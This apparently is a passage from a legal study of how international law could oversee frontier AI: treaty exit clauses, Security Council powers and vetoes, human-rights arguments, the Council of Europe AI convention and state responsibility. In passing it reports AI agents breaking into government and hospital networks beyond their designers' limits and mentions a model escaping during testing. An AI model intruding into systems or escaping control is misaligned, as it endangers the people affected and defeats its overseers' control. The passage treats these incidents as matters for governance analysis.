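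Many governments disputed that calculation and never accepted the withdrawal. The dispute had little practical effect, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council responded with Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. So the right to withdraw did not prevent the Council from acting once it found a threat to the peace. Lasting inspections were harder to secure. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor the shutdown of the Yongbyon nuclear site, under a deal reached in six-country talks, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

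Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applied the history of exit clauses to a cap on computation that NATO members and China would agree to. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. While the agreement was in force, a party could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

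Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outside state acquired enough chips to catch up, members could respond before it finished building. But a member that plans to defect may already have the computing power it needs. Larkfield, for example, has its cluster and needs just under four months for its run. If its home state gave notice and kept to the cap until the notice expired, the other parties would have nearly eight months before the model was finished. They would have only about four months if the company secretly started the run on the day of the notice.

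An exit clause allows a party to leave when the agreement matters most, but it also makes joining easier for governments that expect their view of AI to change. Finke assumes that the parties could not switch off one another's chips and would be held back mainly by concern for their reputations. In that situation, a state with no lawful way out might well break the agreement, and if it also hid what it was doing, that would be worse than leaving openly.

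If no outside state could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships. The treaty is a doubtful precedent because any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, with termination possible from the end of 1936. Japan did so at the first opportunity.

General treaty law provides another, very narrow ground for withdrawal. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members could qualify. I doubt it, because anyone negotiating a cap on AI would foresee that, and the International Court of Justice said in 1997 that the rule applies only in exceptional cases.

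### The US–China dialogue

States can also cooperate without accepting an overseer, which leaves them little to withdraw from. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

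A channel lets each government tell the other what has gone wrong. It falls short of oversight because it gives neither government a right to examine the other's developers and involves no independent body that could judge whether a report was complete. If one of Larkfield's agents broke into a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That could be very valuable in a crisis, even if the Chinese government had to take the explanation on trust.

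The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their warships. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for manoeuvring and provided for annual reviews between the two navies, without third-party oversight. It remained in force through the rest of the Cold War. But each navy could see a near-collision for itself, whereas a government may never learn that a model escaped during testing in the other country. A bilateral channel also excludes Australia and Barbados, although an incident that began in either power could harm them.

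### What Chapter VII requires

The Security Council can impose oversight on a home state that has not agreed to it. This power still rests partly on consent, because every UN member agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined (Article 25 of the Charter). Under Article 103, that duty prevails over the member's obligations under other treaties. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

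Before using those powers, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It may then order non-military measures, such as sanctions (Article 41), or authorise military action (Article 42). A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States).

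The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The Council has found such threats in civil wars, terrorism and the aftermath of a coup in Haiti. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal called the phrase more of a political concept, though it added that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. No court routinely reviews these findings. If nine members, including all five permanent members, were prepared to call a training run a threat to the peace, the home state would have few legal means of stopping them.

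### Iraq and Resolution 1540

The most intrusive inspections the Council has ordered were in Iraq. In August 1990 the Council found that the invasion of Kuwait had breached international peace. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, it adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A Special Commission could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others the commission chose, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted the resolution in writing because a formal ceasefire depended on it.

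The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, but Iraq obstructed them from the start. In September 1991 its forces held a team for four days in a Baghdad car park to recover documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and none returned for nearly four years.

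Resolution 687 shows that the Council can lawfully order inspection of a state's most secret facilities, but it is a poor model for frontier AI in most other ways. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost a war, and foreign forces were ready to act if it refused. No one can put comparable pressure on the states where most frontier developers work. Model weights are also easier to move than chemical shells, and Larkfield could copy its weights to another site before inspectors arrived.

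Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, is a more useful precedent. It followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology abroad. The Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. Every state must outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire these weapons, secure related materials and control their export. A committee of the Council reviews states' reports but cannot carry out inspections.

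The Council had first imposed general duties of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Critics objected that fifteen governments were legislating for the whole world. Pakistan and India raised this concern before the vote on Resolution 1540, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it. The critics had a point, because states can choose whether to join an ordinary treaty. Defenders replied that terrorists would look for the state with the weakest laws and that a treaty would take years.

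The same reasoning could support a resolution requiring every state to make developers secure dangerous model weights against theft. Resolution 1540 may already require some of this. It defines related materials to include technology on a state's own control list that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If Larkfield's home state put such weights on its list, the resolution would arguably require the state to protect them. That argument would not apply to a model with no relevant weapons capability.

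Security Council members still find it difficult to agree on new technology in their counter-terrorism work. For the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, they planned a statement on terrorism at a meeting that was also to cover militants' use of AI. Talks over the statement's language on technology were reportedly tense (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

### The veto

The states best placed to oversee frontier developers can also veto Security Council resolutions. The United States and China can each block a resolution aimed at their own companies. Britain could do the same for Google DeepMind, and France for Mistral. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII.

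A resolution ordering Larkfield to stop its run would therefore have a chance of passing only if Larkfield's home state lacked a veto and no permanent member protected it. In theory, Canada might face such an order. The order would be lawful, but small and middle-sized states would have good reason to call it unfair if much larger runs continued in California.

A general resolution on theft or terrorist misuse is more plausible, because it would mainly confirm what the permanent members already want from other states. The United States' rejection of global governance structures would be an obstacle even to that, though it could abstain, which does not count as a veto. If a veto did block action, the General Assembly could debate the matter and recommend measures, but it could not order inspections.

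### France's case for the Council

France took the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models to the Security Council in September 2026. Explaining the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that both companies had already promised better security and that models that act outside their designers' limits are a very real threat. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued at the meeting that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit.

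Other members were sympathetic to varying degrees. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British foreign secretary said that the Council was founded to address "the greatest collective challenges of our time". FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* reported that Greece wanted the Council to examine AI's consequences for peace and security without replacing the bodies that write technical rules, and that Latvia proposed an informal group of experts.

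The Council did not need a finding under Article 39 to hold this discussion. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* records that the Council had already held an open debate on AI in September 2025, under the general agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security". ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists four questions for the 2026 meeting, none of which was whether to declare a threat to the peace. They concerned the risks to peace, the responses of states and others, diplomatic measures, and ways to evaluate and verify models.

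French officials have also varied their language. Before the meeting, a diplomatic source spoke of the existential threat that AI "could" pose to humanity (Boursorama, *IA*, 2026). In a post on X on 30 October, Barrot called the risks a real "challenge" to international peace and security (Arabic version in El Balad, 2026). In November, France's UN ambassador warned of military and malicious uses that may threaten peace and security (Kilani, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

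The difference between "may threaten" and "is a threat" has legal consequences. Under Chapter VI of the Charter, the Council can investigate disputes and situations likely to endanger peace and make recommendations. It can impose binding measures under Chapter VII only if a threat already exists. The Council has used both kinds of wording for disease. In Resolution 2177 of 2014, it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat", and in Resolution 2532 of 2020, it called Covid-19 "likely to endanger" peace and security. France's November wording is closer to that of the Covid-19 resolution.

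The Ebola resolution helps France because it shows that a threat to the peace need not involve an army or even hostile intent. Resolution 1540 helps more, since the Council treated the spread of dangerous capabilities as a threat without waiting for an attack. If good evidence showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the model's theft or public release would fit that precedent well.

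The summer's break-ins fit less well. They were serious, but they were intrusions into computer systems and had not brought any states close to conflict. An AI agent's intrusion into a military network would be a much stronger case if it looked like an enemy attack. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Barrot also compared AI with the atom at the start of the nuclear age. That comparison supports regulation in general, but in Resolution 1540 the Security Council treated the spread of weapons as the threat, not nuclear research or power stations.

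France therefore has a good case that the Council may discuss frontier AI and investigate particular incidents, and a reasonable case that the Council could find the spread of models with weapons capabilities to be a threat to the peace. Its case is weakest for an ordinary training run like Larkfield's, where any harm depends on later events and experts disagree about the risk. "Threat to the peace" is so open a phrase that the Council could still apply it to such a run, but only if the United States and China agreed or abstained.

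## Human rights as a limit on domestic jurisdiction

A home state that stays out of an AI treaty and can count on a Security Council veto may still have to answer serious human rights questions, because these are not solely its domestic affair. If a frontier model threatens people's lives, outside bodies could use this exception to domestic jurisdiction to examine how the home state regulates the developer. States developed the exception in disputes over racial discrimination, and its limits come largely from that history.

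### The Indian complaint of 1946

Article 55(c) of the UN Charter requires the UN to promote "universal respect for, and observance of, human rights" without distinction as to race, sex, language or religion. Members pledge in Article 56 to act with the UN to achieve this. The Charter does not list the rights, and lawyers disagreed from the start about whether the pledge was a legal duty. Kelsen thought it too vague to bind anyone, whereas Lauterpacht thought a government that violated basic rights broke the pledge.

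In 1946, the UN General Assembly's first year, South Africa passed a law that restricted where Indians could own or occupy land, and India complained to the UN. South Africa asked the Assembly to remove the complaint from its agenda, arguing that the matter was essentially domestic. The Assembly kept it on the agenda, according to South African History Online.

India argued that the first emigrants had left for South Africa on the understanding that they and their descendants would have the same rights as other citizens, and that the new law violated the commitment to human rights in the Charter's preamble. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, had written an early draft of that preamble. He relied on Article 2(7), the Charter's clause on domestic jurisdiction, and warned against foreign states using domestic issues as a political weapon, according to a New Zealand report on the session,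 now in the National Library of New Zealand. He had a reasonable legal point, since no internationally recognised list of human rights existed yet. Smuts did not object to free discussion, but he wanted the International Court of Justice to advise on whether the matter was domestic.

The United States, Britain and Sweden backed a rival to the Franco-Mexican draft, and South Africa withdrew its own text in favour of that rival, according to another page of the report in the National Library of New Zealand. The Assembly adopted the Franco-Mexican draft on 8 December by 32 votes to 15, with 7 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Treatment of Indians in the Union of South Africa* (1946) states that the dispute had damaged friendly relations between India and South Africa. It says South Africa should treat Indians in line with its agreements with India and with the Charter, and it asks both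 governments to report back.

The resolution is weaker evidence for a human-rights exception than it first appears. If the agreements with India were binding, which South Africa denied, they could have made the dispute international under the Permanent Court's 1923 test, regardless of human rights. But the Assembly also applied the Charter to people whom South Africa regarded as its own citizens, without waiting for a list of rights or the Court's advice.

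South Africa repeated its objection for years. In May 1949 it asked an Assembly committee to settle the question of competence before discussing the substance, but lost by 33 votes to 7, with 10 abstentions, according to a committee report to the UN General Assembly (1949). It also argued that a right to interfere would have dangerous consequences for small powers, according to a later New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand. Most of the countries that gained independence over the next two decades supported UN action against South Africa, even though small states had reason to fear interference.

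### Apartheid and the 1977 arms embargo

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of December 1948 supplied the missing list of rights, although the UN General Assembly adopted it as a common standard and not as a treaty. The Assembly's *Treatment of people of Indian origin in the Union of South Africa* (1950) cited the Declaration and described apartheid as "necessarily based on doctrines of racial discrimination". From 1952 the Assembly debated apartheid as a whole. The agreements with India had little to do with most of the people affected, so the case now depended much more on human rights.

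Governments that had defended South Africa's legal position began to change their minds after police killed 69 demonstrators at Sharpeville in March 1960. Britain accepted in 1961 that the UN could consider apartheid, though only because it regarded the case as unique. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's racial policy in Namibia was "a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the Charter" (paragraph 131). This supported Lauterpacht's view that the Charter imposes real duties. But South Africa had received Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, so it could never easily call the territory a domestic matter.

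In 1963 the Security Council asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa. It made the embargo mandatory in November 1977 with Resolution 418, the first time it had imposed mandatory sanctions on a UN member. The resolution condemned the government's violence against its African population and its attacks on neighbouring countries, but the Council identified South Africa's acquisition of arms, not apartheid itself, as the threat to the peace. A coalition that wanted binding measures against an AI developer's home state would likewise need the Council to find a threat to the peace, because a human-rights argument alone could lead only to recommendations.

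### Complaints about any country

The UN's Commission on Human Rights decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. By the 1960s, many African and Asian members of its parent body, the Economic and Social Council, wanted action on southern Africa. Resolution 1235 of 1967 let the Commission examine gross violations in public and study situations that showed a consistent pattern of them. Resolution 1503 of 1970 added a confidential procedure for petitions showing "a consistent pattern of gross and reliably attested violations".

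Both procedures covered more than racial discrimination. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the Commission appointed a working group on the country, and the military government eventually let it visit in 1978. But the procedures had a high threshold, a consistent pattern of gross violations, and a single break-in by one of Larkfield's agents would not meet it.

At a world conference in Vienna in June 1993, 171 states declared by consensus that the promotion and protection of all human rights is "a legitimate concern of the international community" (Part I, paragraph 4). China joined the consensus, though three months earlier in Bangkok it and other Asian governments had stressed non-interference and opposed the use of human rights as political pressure. The Vienna Declaration is not a treaty, and the vague word "concern" gives no institution any particular power. Still, a government that accepted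 the declaration can hardly claim that a serious human-rights question is purely a domestic matter.

The Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006, periodically reviews the human rights record of every UN member. Other governments could use a review to ask a home state how it protects people from dangerous AI, without first proving a violation. But the review depends on the state's cooperation, and the United States did not attend its review scheduled for November 2025.

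### Discussion, investigation and force

The human-rights exception allows outsiders to discuss and criticise a country's record, recommend changes and gather evidence, but it does not by itself give investigators a right to enter. When North Korea refused to admit a UN commission of inquiry in 2013, the commission held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the next year it reported crimes against humanity. An inquiry into Larkfield could interview former employees, test any model on public sale and examine the hospital's network. It would probably learn less than the Korean inquiry did, because former employees may know little about how a model behaves after further training, whereas people who escape from a prison camp can describe what happened there.

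Human rights treaties can give outsiders more power to scrutinize how a state acts within its borders. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must report to the Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts. The Committee can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted a separate protocol. France and Canada have accepted it, while the United States and Britain have not. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

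The human rights exception to domestic jurisdiction does not permit force unless the Security Council authorises it. In *Nicaragua*, the United States Congress had accused the Sandinista government of violating human rights. The International Court of Justice agreed that no state may violate them with impunity, but said that where treaties protect human rights, the monitoring arrangements in those treaties apply (paragraph 267). It then held that force "could not be the appropriate method to monitor or ensure" respect for human rights, and found mining ports and arming rebels incompatible with a strictly humanitarian aim (paragraph 268).

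States often impose sanctions over human rights. They have not read the remark about treaties as ruling out peaceful sanctions, although a strict reading might. Human-rights obligations also narrow the matters that a state may decide freely, so pressing a government to respect them is easier to defend against a charge of intervention than pressing it to sign a treaty.

The main challenge to the ban on force came in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. An independent international commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Britain claims a narrow right of humanitarian intervention, but few governments agree, and developing countries rejected the idea as a group in 2000. A government could not use the human-rights exception to justify an attack on Larkfield's data centre. Even the right Britain claims would require an extreme humanitarian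 emergency already under way.

### Regional rules and the responsibility to protect

Regions have balanced human rights and non-interference in very different ways.

| Arrangement | Subject | Strongest measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | The rights in the convention | Binding judgment | European Court of Human Rights |
| African Union, Article 4(h) | War crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity | Intervention, including force | Heads of state and government |
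| ASEAN | Human rights in general | Advice | Member governments by consensus |
| Responsibility to protect | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity | Collective action, including force | UN Security Council |

The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000 with the Rwandan genocide in recent memory, bars member states from interfering in one another's internal affairs (Article 4(g)). But it gives the Union itself a right to intervene in grave circumstances (Article 4(h)). African governments agreed in advance to a power the UN General Assembly does not have. Lawyers disagree about whether this consent is enough for the Union to use force, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement by regional bodies.

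The African Union has never used Article 4(h). In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and said it would recommend intervention if the government refused them. Burundi refused, and the heads of state dropped the plan the next month.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) included both non-interference and respect for human rights in Article 2(2) of its 2007 charter. Its human-rights commission, created in 2009, is advisory and cannot rule on complaints. The commission decides by consensus, so the representative of an accused government can block a decision. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, ASEAN took the considerable step of keeping the head of the junta away from its summits, but that decision came from its leaders, not the commission.

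The responsibility to protect is a worldwide political commitment that UN members accepted at their 2005 World Summit (paragraphs 138 and 139 of the outcome document). Each state must protect its population from the four crimes in the table. If peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its population, other states are prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case. The commitment does not change the permanent members' veto power.

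An earlier version of the responsibility to protect would have suited AI better. In 2001 the international commission that proposed the idea included large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended", and mentioned natural and environmental catastrophes. The 2005 summit dropped these. In 2008 a cyclone left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar, and the country's military obstructed foreign aid. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the responsibility to protect, but other governments objected that it did not cover natural disasters. A catastrophic accident with a frontier model would face the same objection. A careless training run would not be a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

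States have also become warier of the responsibility to protect since 2011, when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. The campaign ended with the fall of Muammar Gaddafi's government, and Russia and China accused NATO of exceeding its mandate. Proponents of AI oversight have little to gain from comparing it to the responsibility to protect, because that would associate incident reports and model tests with regime change, the outcome many governments fear most from human-rights enforcement.

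### Rights clauses that restrain the overseer

Human rights limit international bodies and their members as well as home states. The UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, protects both states and individuals. Article 5 requires parties to respect sovereign equality and non-intervention, and gives no party the right to exercise another state's official functions on that state's territory. Article 6 requires parties to apply the convention consistently with international human-rights law and rules out any interpretation that would permit suppressing rights such as freedom of expression.

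Governments fought over Article 6 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime. In the final negotiations in August 2024, Iran forced a vote on deleting the paragraph that says the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, and lost by a wide margin. Human-rights groups and technology companies still thought the convention's safeguards were too weak, partly because they depend heavily on each country's own law. A general clause helps a court or official who wants to refuse an abusive request, but it does little in countries where officials are willing to comply.

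An AI treaty would need similar clauses. Inspectors looking for evidence of misuse might ask for Larkfield's records of customer conversations, including medical and political questions. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. The treaty could let inspectors see aggregated records by default and require a court order for identifiable ones.

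Limits on research are harder to reconcile with human rights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to impart information of all kinds, though governments may restrict it by law where necessary to protect national security or public order, among other aims. A ban on publishing instructions for a biological weapon would easily meet this test. A ban on papers about ordinary efficiency gains would be much harder to justify as necessary, since most of those gains also have harmless uses.

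### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius requires each party to keep AI activities consistent with its obligations to protect human rights (Article 4). The Council of Europe (2024) explained in a separate report that the convention was not intended to create new human rights or human-rights obligations. The drafters therefore assumed that states already had such obligations when they regulated AI. If they were right, the human-rights effects of AI were not a purely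 domestic matter even before the convention.

The convention's duties are firmest for government use of AI. Parties must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf (Article 3(1)(a)). For other private activity, parties must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how (Article 3(1)(b)): they can apply the convention's main duties to companies, or declare that they will take other appropriate measures. According to the explanatory report, those other measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

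Few states have announced their choice so far. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations:

- Norway will apply the main duties to private actors.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it did not specify.
- The EU will apply the main duties through the AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on its market, make them available or use them there.

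The EU's wording does not mention companies that only develop a model, so it may leave the same gap as the AI Act for models that stay inside the company.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised the convention's unclear scope as a threat to legal certainty, particularly given the private sector's role in AI. The criticism is especially strong for frontier AI because nearly all its developers are private. A home state could join the convention, rely on voluntary commitments from Larkfield and plausibly claim to have met its obligation.

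The other main complaint concerns the exemption for national security. Opinio Juris called Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively. These criticisms go a little too far, because security work must still comply with human-rights law. Under the explanatory report, the convention also covers dual-use systems to the extent that they serve purposes other than national security. On that reading, one defence contract would not exempt the whole of Larkfield's model. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and each party is the first to judge its own security interests.

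The research exclusion has more exceptions than the national security exclusion. Under Article 3(3), the convention would normally not cover a training run on isolated computers, but it would probably cover a test in which an agent could break into a hospital network. Even for excluded research, parties must exchange relevant information about significant risks, as appropriate (Article 25(2)). According to the explanatory report, once a company makes a model available, the model's earlier design and development should in principle comply too.

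The convention's own oversight is light, with no international inspectors. Each party sets up an independent national mechanism (Article 26) and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining (Article 24). Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means (Article 29). Each party must consider for itself whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban (Article 16(4)), and the clause refers to uses, not to training.

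The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Article 30). On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which ratified at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău in May (Council of Europe, 2026). Four more ratifications are needed, and because the EU is not a member state, at least three must come from member states. The convention would enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification.

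The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the convention but are not obliged to carry it out until they ratify it. The United States signed under President Biden, and its current government, which rejects global AI governance, looks unlikely to ratify. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention enters into force, if every party agreed to invite it (Article 31).

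### The argument from the right to life

Advocates of oversight do not have to wait for the convention, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects the right to life in Article 6. The argument for bringing frontier AI within the human-rights exception runs as follows:

1. Serious human-rights questions are not a state's domestic affair alone.
2. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
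3. Some frontier AI development is a reasonably foreseeable threat to life.
4. The duty extends to people abroad whom a company in the state's territory may harm.
5. A home state's regulation of such development is therefore not its domestic affair alone.

The Vienna Declaration and the history of apartheid support the premise that serious human-rights questions within one state concern other states. Few governments would now deny this in general, though they often disagree about which questions are serious.

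The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) interprets Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and entities, including companies, provided that the measures do not impose disproportionate burdens on the state (paragraph 21). General comments are not binding, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give the Committee's interpretation great weight.

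International bodies have applied the same principle to dangerous industries, even where the state intended no harm. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee found that Paraguay had violated the same right by failing to control pesticide spraying on commercial soya farms, after a farmer had died.

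Whether frontier AI poses a foreseeable threat to life depends on the model and the evidence. The claim that it does is most convincing when independent tests show that a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Paragraph 66 of General Comment 36 requires states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. An agent that has already entered hospital networks also poses a foreseeable threat. For an ordinary training run with no sign of dangerous capabilities, the claim depends on contested predictions.

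Under paragraph 22 of the general comment, states must take appropriate measures to ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people outside it. An AI agent that disables a foreign hospital fits this wording well. A terrorist who downloads published weights and uses them to make a weapon fits it less well, because the terrorist's own decision makes the company's contribution less direct.

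If the argument succeeds, outsiders may ask the home state what it has done, assess the answer and recommend more. For example, the Human Rights Committee could ask about independent testing or the security of model weights when it reviews a home state's report. The argument does not give anyone a right to inspect Larkfield or order it to stop. China has not ratified the Covenant and so has no duties under it. Critics of Chinese developers would have to rely on the Charter and customary law.

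### Risk without a victim

The Istanbul and Paraguay cases concerned people who had died, whereas a training run may never kill anyone. General Comment 36 partly answers this objection by stating that a state can violate Article 6 if it fails to respond to a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies (paragraph 7). Without this rule, a government that ignored an unsafe dam would not violate Article 6 until the dam burst and killed someone.

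The Committee has nevertheless been cautious about distant risks. In 1996 it rejected a complaint by residents of Tahiti about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, because they had not shown a risk to their lives serious enough for them to count as victims. In a decision published in 2020, it rejected a complaint by a man who said that rising seas made it unsafe for New Zealand to return him to Kiribati. The Committee accepted that the country might become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but thought this left time for governments to act.

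A complaint against Larkfield's training run would probably fail for similar reasons, because no particular person could yet show a real risk of dying from it. But the Committee does not need an individual victim to review a state's report, so it could still ask about the precautions then. This only partly answers the objection. Uncertain harm can justify questions and modest duties, such as independent tests before release, but it is much weaker support for a ban that could eliminate an industry in a country.

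### Victims abroad

The human-rights exception developed mainly to protect people from their own governments. Australians and Barbadians are not under American authority as Americans are, so a critic can argue that America's human-rights obligations do not cover their safety. Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to protect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as requiring both conditions, which would exclude nearly everyone abroad.

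The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and in paragraph 63 of the general comment it treats people as within a state's jurisdiction if the state has power or effective control over their enjoyment of the right to life. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the more common test is control over the person. The Committee's approach suits AI because a home state may control a company that can harm foreigners without controlling the foreigners themselves, but it is also more controversial for that reason. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled inadmissible a climate case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 32 other countries, partly because control over emissions did not give those countries jurisdiction over people in Portugal.

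The objection therefore carries weight against a complaint by foreign victims, but it does not make the matter domestic. A model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens Americans as well as Australians, and the United States must protect its own residents on any reading of the Covenant, so the Committee can raise the subject. If a home state argues that the victims are foreign, it can hardly also claim that the harm is an internal affair, and it would then have to answer under the customary rules on cross-border harm.

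### Selective use and overreach

Governments have applied the exception unevenly. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating a UN report about abuses in Xinjiang. China's power and apartheid South Africa's isolation probably explain more of the difference in treatment than legal principle does. If the Council applied the exception to AI in the same way, small countries with one or two developers might face more scrutiny than the United States or China.

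A serious human-rights question remains an international concern even when enforcement is unequal, but unequal enforcement gives governments a reason to distrust the institutions. Asking every home state the same questions would be fairer than waiting for a majority to single one out. The Council's periodic review already covers all UN members, though a powerful state can refuse to take part.

A broader difficulty is that many things threaten life. In paragraph 26 of the general comment, the Committee mentions gun violence and traffic among the general conditions that states should address. Its reasoning about AI therefore also makes speed limits an international matter, though only to a small extent. The Committee may ask a state about road deaths, and governments have generally tolerated such questions, but they would not accept an international body that set the speed limits. Similarly,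 the human-rights exception gives good support to questions, reports and recommendations about AI, but very little to a power to license or stop a training run.

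## State responsibility for private developers

When a foreign company's AI agent breaks into a government's computers, that government can try to hold the company's home state responsible in two ways. It can argue attribution, meaning that the company's conduct was legally the state's own. It can also argue that the state breached its duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable measures against harm that others within its jurisdiction may cause abroad. Australia could try both arguments over the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare website in June 2026, but neither fits the facts well.

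### When a company acts for its state

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of the rules on attribution. The commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a guide to customary law. Private conduct is attributable to a state only under one of these articles. Four articles matter most for developers.

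| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state | A ministry runs an AI agent itself |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they use that authority | A company decides visa applications under a statute |
| 8 | People or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A developer attacks a foreign network on an intelligence agency's orders |
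| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government claims a company's attack as its own act |

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers every level of government, so the conduct of a California court or regulator counts as conduct of the United States. Article 5 covers a company's conduct only when the company is exercising governmental authority. In the commission's commentary, for example, a railway company's use of police powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state, so China would not automatically be responsible for a developer with state investors.

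The test for control under Article 8 comes from *Nicaragua*. The United States supported the contras and even helped select their targets, but the International Court of Justice held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place (paragraph 115).

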